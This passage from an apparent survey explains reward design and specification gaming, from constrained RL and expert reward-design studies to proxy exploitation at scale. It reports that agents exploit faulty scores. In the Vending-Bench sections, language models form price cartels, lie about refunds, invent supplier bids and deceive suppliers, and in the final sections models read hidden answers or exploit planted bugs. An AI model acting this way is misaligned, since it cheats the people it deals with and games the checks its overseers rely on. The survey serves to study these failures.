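Looking one move ahead wasn't always enough either. Greedy Search, which does this, averaged −5.15 and had no rational runs on either level in the earlier study. With a waiter on the board, an agent that detects the fatal mint only one move ahead may be unable to escape.

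### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer often knows how many accidents are acceptable but not what penalty would produce that number. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer specify the limit directly:

maximise J_reward(π), subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

J_reward is the expected return, J_cost is the expected number of accidents, and d is the limit. In a common method, the agent trains on

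J_reward(π) − λ × (J_cost(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the penalty per accident, and it adjusts itself during training:

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + η × (J_cost(π) − d)

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent's accidents exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it.

Suppose a car can drive in three ways.

| Driving style | Points per trip | Crashes per 100 trips |
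|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 5 |
| Moderate | 90 | 1 |
| Very slow | 60 | 0 |

To get moderate driving with a fixed penalty, the designer has to choose a value between 250 and 3,000 points. Below that range the car scores higher by driving fast, and above it by driving very slowly. If the designer instead sets a limit of one crash per 100 trips, they don't have to guess a penalty, because the multiplier starts at zero and rises until fast driving is no longer worthwhile. If the car later learns to drive fast with only one crash per 100 trips, the limit already allows it.

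*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) proposes this approach for specifying behaviour in video games. The designer writes a yes-or-no test for each unwanted behaviour and sets how often that behaviour may occur. The designer can also make success at the main task a constraint, which keeps the agent from meeting all its other limits by doing nothing useful. The adjustable weights that Leenders and colleagues used for commands in μRTS work in a similar way.

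The limit applies to the average, so a single trip can still go badly. The agent will also exceed the limit while it learns, and the multiplier has no effect on any harm that the accident counter misses.

### A robot that hides the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested a simpler version of this idea. A robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares and a bin can vacuum up dirt, carry one unit at a time to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, and changes in this count are the proxy reward. The true reward is 1 for each unit of dirt delivered to the bin.

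Covering a square raises the count as much as vacuuming it and takes less work. A robot trained on the sensor alone covered two squares and delivered nothing. Osei then deducted 2 points if the robot was still carrying dirt at the end of the episode, and 2 points for covering dirt, so covering now lost 1 point overall. The final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

The multiplier stayed at 2 throughout, so this was an ordinary fixed penalty. The penalised robot also had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and examples of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the examples and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the unpenalised robot, so the examples seem to have been essential. As in Pommerman, penalising the wrong behaviour wasn't enough to teach the agent the right one.

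Osei proves that in this grid

sensor gain = deliveries + penalised events

because the robot covers, delivers or abandons every unit that disappears from the sensor. The proof makes the penalty exact, but it also limits what the experiment can show. Subtracting one point per penalised event from the sensor gain leaves the number of deliveries, which is the true reward. A designer who can detect all these events could have rewarded deliveries in the first place. In most real cases of gaming, the designer doesn't know the exploits in advance.

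Osei also derives a guarantee for a version where the robot can never cause more than K penalised events. Its deliveries are then at least the sensor gain minus K. Osei didn't train this version, and a robot that does nothing also satisfies the guarantee.

The reported results contain two inconsistencies. Osei writes that the final policy no longer abandoned dirt, but the accounts show a sensor gain of 3, two deliveries and one penalised event. Since the robot covered nothing, it must have been carrying a unit at the end. The sensor reading of the robot without the penalty rose from 20 to 23, but its accounts show a gain of only 2.

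Discounting may explain the undelivered unit. The penalty for carrying dirt comes only on the last of 40 steps, and γ was 0.95. When the robot picks up dirt 14 steps before the end, the discounted 2-point penalty is worth less than 1 point, so picking it up and never delivering it is better than leaving it on the floor. Delivering it would be better still, but the robot has to find the way. The network also had no information about how much time was left.

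These results all come from one grid layout and one final run per robot. They show that a penalty together with good examples can remove a known exploit, but they don't show that the robot would clean a different room.

### Harm that the score leaves out

If a score leaves out some kind of harm, an agent loses no points for causing it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that ignores the passengers' experience. A car trained on it may accelerate and brake violently, because a smooth ride earns nothing.

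*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduces MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The agent reads each scene, picks what to do next, and earns points for reaching achievements in the story. Separate labels, written by a language model, record whether its choices involve deception, physical harm, seeking power or other misconduct. These labels don't affect the points, so an agent can betray a friend for an achievement without losing points.

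They found some tension between earning points and behaving ethically. Instructions to behave morally reduced the harm, as did a separate model that marked down actions it classified as immoral. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) had used a similar artificial conscience on older text adventures. Such a model penalises harm that the game ignores, but its output is also a proxy. It may miss harm that the text describes indirectly, or penalise a harmful act that prevents something worse.

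Tests for language models also often have no penalty for wrong answers. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong one or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this grading rewards models for stating guesses as facts. If a wrong answer loses p points, a model that is right with probability c expects c − (1 − c) × p points from answering, which is more than "I don't know" earns only when c is above p / (1 + p). This threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point and 75% with a penalty of 3. The paper recommends stating the threshold in the test's instructions, so that a model can answer only when its confidence is above it.

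## How designers choose and correct a score

Most designers choose a score by trial and error. They write a reward, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does and change the numbers until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert users of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers then watched 30 experts design rewards this way for a game small enough to work out the best policy for any reward.

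### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

The game, Hungry-Thirsty, takes place on a walled grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the goal is to be hungry for as few of them as possible. Eating relieves hunger for only one step, so the agent has to keep eating. It can't eat while thirsty, and on each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, after which it stays thirsty until it drinks. A good agent therefore drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

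The experts had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward made of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been enough, because it expresses the goal and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added points or penalties for other states.

Booth and colleagues worked out the best policy under each submitted reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the intended behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 experts (53%) submitted a reward that fails on some maps even if the agent learns perfectly.

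One expert's reward looked like this:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Fed, thirsty | 0.5 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |

The order of the states is sensible, but an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 points a step without ever eating. If it goes for food instead, it earns 0.5 points a step on the way out, eats for ten steps on average before it gets thirsty, earning 9.5 points, and then loses 0.05 points a step on the way back. The table compares the two strategies for the shortest and longest distances on the smaller of the study's two grids, without a discount.

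| Distance to the food | Steps in the round trip | Points from the trip | Points from staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 10.85 | 8 |
| 9 | 28 | 13.55 | 14 |

If the route is longer, the agent does better to stay and drink than to make the trip. The trip is even less worthwhile in practice, because the agent has only a 39% chance of covering nine steps before it gets thirsty again.

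Most of the experts (83%) set rewards by judging how good each state was compared with the others. Only 30% mentioned rewards adding up over time. The designer of the reward above was among them, and remarked during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water.

The study's conditions probably made the experts look worse than they would at work. Most were students, they had an hour, and each training run placed the food and water in random corners. Two random corners are opposite each other one time in three, so an expert who trained four agents had about a one in five chance of never seeing that hard layout. But this can't account for 16 failures out of 30, and real tasks are much harder to check than this one.

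### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward can also express the right goal but work well only with the algorithm the designer tested. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

In one experiment, a simple learner was trained on 5,196 different rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, and the rewards were ranked by how many steps the agent spent fed during training. When the discount factor γ was changed from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Agents trained on it were fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 of their 400,000 training steps with γ at 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 with γ at 0.8.

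Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The researchers trained four kinds of learner on each of 107 rewards that the experts had written. For five of the six pairs of learners, the two learners' rankings of the rewards were at most weakly related.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each ranking is based on ten runs per reward, and rewards that barely work will be ranked almost at random. But the difference in the example above persisted over 1,000 further runs.

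The evidence that the experts themselves overfitted is less convincing. Among the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least on the easy maps, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a reward that kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode and chose one that kept it fed for less than one step. However, the test replaced each expert's own algorithm and settings with standard ones, so the 68% also includes experts who submitted a worse reward, whether or not it suited their own learner.

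Overfitting also matters for research. If a team tunes a reward on its own algorithm and then uses that reward to test a rival algorithm, the rival may perform worse because of the reward.

### Checking a score without an agent

Designers can catch some errors before training. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox concedes that there are no established best practices but sketches one possible procedure. The designer picks the few outcomes that separate success from failure, gives each a number, and adjusts the numbers until the total ranks outcomes as the designer would.

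The ranking also has to cover gambles, such as driving a car that usually arrives but sometimes crashes. One way to check the ranking is to calculate the accident rate at which driving and staying parked score the same.

It also helps if the return means something on its own. In a grid where a robot should reach a goal square quickly, Knox compares three rewards:

- With −1 for every step until the goal, the return is the time taken, with a minus sign. The robot can find a route that the designer hadn't thought of.
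- With 1 for every move towards the goal and 0 for any other, the return counts moves towards the goal. The robot earns more by stepping back and forth than by arriving.
- With 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other, the return counts wrong moves. This works as long as the designer knows which moves are wrong. If the designer has misjudged the route, or somebody moves the goal, the mistake becomes part of the task.

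If the designer still wants bonuses to speed up learning, Knox recommends keeping them in a separate function and plotting the total score with and without them during training. If the total that includes bonuses rises while the other falls, that is a warning that the agent is pursuing the bonuses.

### Why the best training reward may not be the goal

All of this assumes that the reward should express the goal as faithfully as possible. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, argue that it often shouldn't. They separate the measure by which the designer judges the agent, which they call fitness, from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward is then whichever one produces the most fitness:

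best reward = the r that maximises the average of F(life of an agent that learns from r)

F measures the fitness of everything the agent does over its life, including its clumsy early attempts, and is averaged over all the environments the agent might face. The definition does not require r to resemble F.

Hungry-Thirsty comes from this paper. In the original version, the agent lived for 75,000 steps, and its fitness was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and many beat every reward based only on hunger. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither.

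The experts in the later study had good reason to reward drinking, but most of them did it in the wrong way. The best reward makes quenching thirst worth only 0.04 points a step, and an agent that stays at the water still loses 0.01 points a step. Only values in a narrow range around 0.04 did better than rewards based on hunger alone. With some rewards that gave a stronger incentive to drink, the agent spent far more time free of thirst but ate less.

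The same group found a much larger effect in a follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird lives in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of another corridor, and the bird can't see it until reaching the worm's square. The table gives the average number of worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps.

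| What the bird learned from | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 point per worm, which is the goal itself | 1.1 |
| No reward, so it moved at random | 60.5 |
| The best reward found | 408.7 |

The bird plans with a model of its world learned from experience, on the assumption that its current view contains everything relevant. Once the bird has found a worm somewhere, the model keeps predicting food there, so a bird rewarded only for worms gets stuck. The best reward added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that square. Repeating an action immediately earns no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. The bonus had almost seven times the weight of the reward for eating.

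As a statement of the goal, this reward is badly wrong, because it gives far more for touring the corridors than for eating. It works because it compensates for a particular weakness in the bird. A potential-based bonus could not compensate for it for long, because the bonus's influence fades as the agent learns, and this bird has to keep exploring all its life.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how the advantage depends on the agent's limits. They let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. With eight steps or more, it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and no reward beat the goal itself. With fewer steps, a better reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. In the version with the hidden worm, the best reward brought 0.075 worms per step over long runs, but a bird that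 kept track of the corridors it had already checked got 0.115. Improving the agent, when a designer can do so, may therefore help more than improving its reward.

An agent's lifespan is a limit of the same kind. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) includes an experiment called Fish-or-Bait, in which the best reward depends on how long the agent lives. To use invented numbers, suppose that eating bait earns 1 point per step from the start, while fishing earns nothing for the 400 steps it takes to learn and 3 points per step after that. Over a life of N steps, bait earns N points and fishing earns 3 × (N − 400), so fishing is better only if the agent lives for more than 600 steps. For a shorter life, the designer should reward eating bait and not fish, even though a fish is worth more. For a long life, points for bait are a greed trap, and the agent may learn faster without them.

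### Evolving the points

A search over thousands of rewards is practical in a small grid. For larger games, designers can let the points evolve while the agents learn. DeepMind reported doing this in 2019 for a capture-the-flag game in Quake III Arena. The game gives points for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Each agent in a population had its own values for these events and learned from them, while a slower process compared the agents by how often they won. Agents that won too rarely received the settings of more successful ones, including their event values, with small random changes. The resulting agents won more often than strong human players.

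In this scheme the points only have to help agents win. An event value should disappear from the population if it leads agents to collect points but lose. Huang and colleagues had done a simple version of this in μRTS by training several agents and keeping the one with the best record of wins.

Somebody has to supply the measure of winning used to select rewards. In capture the flag, the rules define it. Sorg explicitly assumes that the designer understands their own preferences and wants the best agent for them. A designer who doesn't know how much a scratched car matters compared with a late arrival can't select rewards this way. If the measure is faulty, the search makes matters worse. For example, evolving rewards for CoastRunners by the game's score would produce boats that circle the lagoon more efficiently.

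### Treating the score as evidence

Another approach is to assume that the designer's score will be imperfect and change how the agent interprets it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017, in which the agent treats the written score as evidence about what the designer wants. Booth and colleagues think their results support this view, because many of the experts' rewards were right for the easy maps but wrong for the hard ones.

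The method assumes that designers choose a score because it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | score) ∝ P(score | goal, practice map) × P(goal)

The chance that a designer writes a given score rises exponentially with how well the resulting behaviour serves the designer's goal on the practice map.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for each extra step, and its designer tests it on a map where going round a patch of grass takes three extra steps. The robot initially assigns equal probability to crossing the grass doing 10 points of harm and doing none. The designer can write a score that penalises grass, which makes the robot go round, or one that ignores it. If the grass matters, going round (−3) is much better than crossing (−10), and the designer would almost certainly write the penalty. If the grass is harmless, crossing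 (0) is better than going round (−3), and the designer would write the penalty only about 5% of the time. If the score does penalise grass, the robot should therefore assign about 95% probability to the grass being harmful to cross.

Now the robot meets lava, which wasn't on the practice map. The score gives lava zero points, so a robot that takes the score literally walks across it to save a few steps. But because the practice map had no lava, the designer was equally likely to choose this score whether lava is harmless or disastrous, and the zero gives no information about which it is. If the robot initially put a 50% chance on lava doing 100 points of harm, that estimate doesn't change. Crossing has an expected loss of 50 points, so the robot goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a hazard of this kind, and robots that planned cautiously given the possible goals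 mostly avoided the lava.

This caution also makes the robot walk round harmless new kinds of paving, and it works only if the robot recognises lava as something new. If its camera detects only colours and lava looks like red brick, the robot will apply what it has learned about brick to the lava.

### Stopping early

A designer can also limit how hard the agent pursues the score. A faulty proxy often works at first and fails only under heavy optimisation, so stopping training before it fails may be enough. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) derives a rule for when to stop.

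The rule follows because the return is a weighted sum. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts F, and each reward is a direction. The return measures how far the point lies in that direction. If the designer knows that the true reward is at most 30° from the proxy, any policy change in a direction less than 60° from the proxy must raise the true return, because that change is less than 90° from the true reward.

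At the start of training, the agent can often move almost straight in the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible in the game, and it can raise the proxy return further only by moving along those limits, at a growing angle to the proxy's direction. If the true reward may be up to θ away from the proxy, the designer stops training once this angle reaches 90° − θ, which is 60° when θ is 30°.

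This guarantees that the true return never falls, but training may stop while it is still rising. The designer also has to know θ, a bound on how wrong the score is, and can only guess it without some idea of what the score leaves out.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

A method based on the correlation definition of a proxy needs a similar number, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues had proposed training on the proxy with a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent to do as well as possible under the least favourable of all the rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy.

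The worst case has a formula. Let P be the average proxy reward per step, measured in standard deviations above the base policy's average, and let D measure how far the new policy's visit counts differ from the base policy's. The improvement in true reward, on the same kind of scale, is then at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

With r at 0.8, a policy with P = 1 and D = 2 is sure to improve the true reward by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A policy with the same proxy reward but D = 5 could make it worse by 0.4, because it behaves much less like the base policy and the correlation is weak evidence of what its behaviour is worth. If a policy does things that the base policy never does, the formula gives no guarantee.

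Liu and colleagues compared their worst-case method with the earlier one on five tasks, including the traffic simulator in which cars had learned to block the on-ramps. Policies trained with their method had better worst-case returns and did about as well on the true reward as those trained with the earlier one. For traffic and a simulated pandemic, they also scored each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. The worst-case method had the highest average score and the smallest spread over a wide range of correlations.

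Part of the gain came from measuring more accurately how unusual the agent's behaviour is. Both methods estimate this with a second neural network. The earlier method had trained that network too little, so its policies still led to situations that the base policy never reached. Training the network for longer improved the earlier method as well.

The worst-case results favour the new method because they measure what it optimises. They also exclude episodes that entered situations unknown to the base policy, where the policy being tested could do the most harm, although the paper reports separately how often this happened. The designer also has to choose r, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to do so. They trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for controlling blood glucose.

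A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and the distance between cars, and shows the designer which weights would hurt the policy most. It did best when the assumption held, but lost its advantage when the true reward depended on a quantity the proxy left out. It is therefore best suited to wrong weights, one of the three kinds of error that Pan and colleagues describe.

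### Scores written by language models

Language models can take over the trial and error of designing rewards. Eureka, a 2023 system, had GPT-4 write rewards in code, trained simulated robots on them, and gave GPT-4 the training statistics so it could improve them. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks tested.

Eureka kept the rewards that did best on a separate measure of success for each task, so it depends on a true measure, as evolved points do. It also tested its rewards with a particular learning algorithm. A language model can try far more rewards in an hour than an expert can, which makes it more likely to find a good one, but also one that happens to suit that algorithm.

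### Scores learned from people

A designer who can't write a score can have a program learn one from people's choices between examples of behaviour. People can still make the same errors as when they write scores. If they prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position, they can teach the program to reward that position for its own sake, as with the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. Booth and colleagues note that earlier research had found non-experts giving feedback in the same short-sighted way as their experts, judging each moment and ignoring how rewards add up. A learned reward can also fit the agent that trained alongside it too closely, and may then fail when a new agent trains on it from scratch.

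*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from the designer's written score and uses people's choices to learn a correction, so people only need to give feedback on what the score got wrong.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight when there are signs that it is unreliable. One sign is disagreement among the agent's multiple value estimates for a situation, which suggests that the agent has little experience of it. The other is disagreement among the people who rated the behaviour. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. It also kept safety violations close to zero when Singha added 10% to 30% noise to the ratings.

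These experiments used three simulated annotators as raters. The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where the estimates or the raters disagree, which is reasonable for random mistakes but would miss a mistake that every rater makes. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, 25 of the 30 experts judged states by how good they looked at that moment. A panel of such raters could agree and still reward the agent for standing at the water.

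## What more capable agents do with the same scores

As the corridor game showed, more skill should help when early points mislead a weak learner, but make things worse when the score rewards the wrong behaviour. A designer therefore can't always rely on a better agent to make up for a flawed score.

### Larger networks and faulty proxies

Pan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether agents exploit a faulty score more as they become more capable. The test used nine faulty proxy scores across four tasks: driving in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a simulated pandemic, giving insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and flying the plane in Riverraid. They trained agents of different ability on each proxy and measured the true reward. Their main measure of ability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending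 on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Effect of larger networks on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No harm |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No harm |
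| Pandemic | No political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth flying | No harm |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | No harm |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Gradual fall |

The sudden drops came when a network passed a certain size and the agent switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to merge onto a busy highway, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged, but larger ones stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed and left the car's passengers stuck. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 cars on the highway. If the self-driving car merges, all 21 slow to 22 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other 20 continue at 25, and the average over all 21 is 23.8.

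A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were usually still positively correlated, even for agents exploiting the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task.

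The traffic results are the most convincing, since hardly anyone would want a car that never leaves the ramp. The pandemic and insulin results depend more on the choice of true reward. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because restrictions without visible illness could cause unrest. In the insulin task, the larger network lowered the patient's health risk but raised the total cost of treatment. Some officials and patients would prefer the larger networks' policies.

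Other measures of ability gave less consistent results. Longer training on the Riverraid proxy for smooth flying first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it on the same proxy. Finer control of the cars and better data on infections each lowered the true reward but did not clearly raise the proxy reward. An agent that exploits the proxy more should earn more proxy reward, so these two results are weaker support for the theory.

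Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to language models in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that any training reward compresses what people want into a few measurable features, so good and bad answers can get the same score. Stronger training then finds the bad answers that are easiest to produce. They expect exploits to escalate with ability, from padding and flattery to invented reasoning, and then to manipulating the evaluator or the tests. Their account organises known cases but doesn't establish how fast exploitation grows. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that large general-purpose models can "supercharge" older failures, but they chose their anecdotes for being surprising, so the collection can't show how common such failures are.

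### Language models on the deceptive games

The evidence that more capable agents are harder to deceive is weaker, at least for language models. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework that hosts Invest and SisterSaviour so that language models can play in text. At each step the model gets the rules in plain language, a map made of letters and its own position, then picks a move. By default it gets no record of its earlier moves.

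Their main comparison covers nine models on six ordinary games, none of which is from the deceptive set. The best model overall, Gemini 3 Flash, won 96% of its games of Escape and 68% of its games of Sokoban, but no model won a game of Boulderdash. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, played the full set of 118 games, which includes Invest, SisterSaviour, DeceptiCoins and WaferThinMints. It won about 10% of its games.

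The model's win rates on the deceptive games mostly don't show whether it fell for the traps. It won 60% of its DeceptiCoins games, where both paths lead to a winning exit, and all its DeceptiZelda games, where the near exit is a safe win worth few points. SisterSaviour would be more informative, because a player can win only by rescuing all three hostages. The appendix lists a 50% win rate there, far above the planners' success rate, but the model had only two attempts per level. The appendix also has at least one inconsistency, because it gives the model a high efficiency on Invest even though Li and colleagues calculate efficiency from winning games and the model won none.

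Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, used the same framework but wrote three new maze games. They tested small open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Letting the models reason before they moved raised the win rate from 7.8% to 43.3%, and having them plan ten moves at a time instead of one raised it from 17.8% to 31%.

In the third maze, the keys and doors along the way are worth up to 4 points and the exit is worth 3. The agents often went straight to the exit and ignored the other points, which is the reverse of a greed trap. Jiwatode and colleagues take this as a weakness in maximising total reward, but the agents may have given more weight to the stated way to win than to the points.

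Deceptive rewards may work differently on a language model that plays from written rules. In DeceptiCoins, each early coin made the learning agent A2C more likely to take the same path again. A language model doesn't learn from the coins in this way during a game, and it can read in the rules that a wall will close behind it. It still has to work out that the longer path is worth more, and better reasoning should help with that. But a model trained on the game's points would face much the same exploration problem as A2C.

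The scores from 2025 are also out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the set had been out for only six months. A model that strong would probably do far better on the ordinary games that earlier models failed at. But ARC-AGI-3 doesn't isolate greed traps, so its results can't replace a test on Invest or SisterSaviour that records points as well as wins.

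### A year of running a shop

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, tests investment over a much longer period. A language model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

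As in Invest, the model has to give up money before it can make more, because ordering stock lowers its balance immediately and sales raise it later. If the model does nothing, a daily fee of $2 uses up the $500 in 250 days. Unsold stock counts for nothing at the end, so the model also has to stop buying early enough to sell what it has.

The best models now handle these delays well. GPT-6 Astra finished with $15,515 on average, about 31 times its starting money. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, finished with $7,524. A straight line through the successive top scores rises by $822 a month. Andon Labs attributes the best results to working steadily throughout the year and finding good prices.

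The best agents now invest despite long delays, but these results don't show that they have solved the learning problem in Invest. A2C had to discover from its rewards that losing points to a banker could increase its score later, whereas a language model has already learned from its training text that shops buy stock before they sell it.

When the designer measures profit also matters. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later Andon Labs test with real money. Three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business that spent nothing would have beaten them all, so a score based on profit after 77 hours favours inaction unless an investment pays off within that time. The test can't show whether any of the businesses would have become profitable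 later.

### Profits and broken promises

Andon Labs tells the model running the vending machine that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". As with the harms that MACHIAVELLI records but doesn't score, cheating a customer doesn't lower the model's score unless it hurts later sales. Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which several models sell at the same location.

According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Inc. describes Opus 4.6 offering a customer a $3.50 refund and then deciding not to pay it. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and showed none of the other behaviour.

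The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements with its competitors, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). One of those competitors, GPT-5.6 Sol, had persuaded the others to accept a minimum price and then immediately undercut them.

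Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among three newer models, but all three deceived suppliers. The table gives average balances for models running a machine alone, while some of the conduct comes from the competitive version.

| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Price-fixing, lies about refunds |
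| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Price-fixing, lies about refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented bids, broken agreements, ignored complaints |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, false claims about agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Concealed duplicate shipments |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |

The comparison doesn't establish that the misconduct produced the profits. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and made less than Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol made more than either without colluding. Refunds are also small, so a model would have to withhold a thousand of them, at $3.50 each, to gain $3,500. Lower prices from deceived suppliers could add more to profits.

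Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but honesty may not explain the lower earnings. At its highest reasoning setting, it also had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and it did poorly on an unrelated Andon Labs test. To measure how honesty affects earnings, a researcher would have to run the same model with and without an instruction to be honest.

### Difficulty, pressure and prohibition

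*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tests how such instructions affect exploitation in games with planted shortcuts, so the researchers know exactly what counts as an exploit. The shortcuts included a hidden file with the answer and a bug in the game's code, and a program recorded every use. Five models played Wordle and two sliding or stacking puzzles at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, exploitation rose with difficulty.

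Task difficulty may explain why greater ability can either increase or reduce exploitation. In the traffic simulator, the exploit earned more than any honest strategy, so a stronger agent had more reason to find it. In a puzzle, a solution earns the same whether the model works it out or reads it from a file. A model that can solve the puzzle gains little from the file, so ability could reduce exploitation there, though the same model might still use the file on a harder puzzle.

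The paper's wider comparison of 12 models also gave mixed results. Exploitation rates averaged over all the shortcuts ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the single-player games, how often models won honestly was almost uncorrelated with how often they used a shortcut. A model's rate on one shortcut also did little to predict its rate on another. For example, GLM-5.1 used the hidden answer in 10% of its attempts but read its opponent's leaked instructions in 60%. Newer models have replaced most of the 12, so the rates themselves may be out of date.

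Pressure in the instructions made surprisingly little difference. The researchers told the models simply to win in some attempts, promised rewards and punishments in others, and in the rest said that the models' existence depended on winning. The Claude and Gemini models exploited less under pressure. Each combination of model, game and type of instruction had only ten attempts, so the researchers could have missed small effects.

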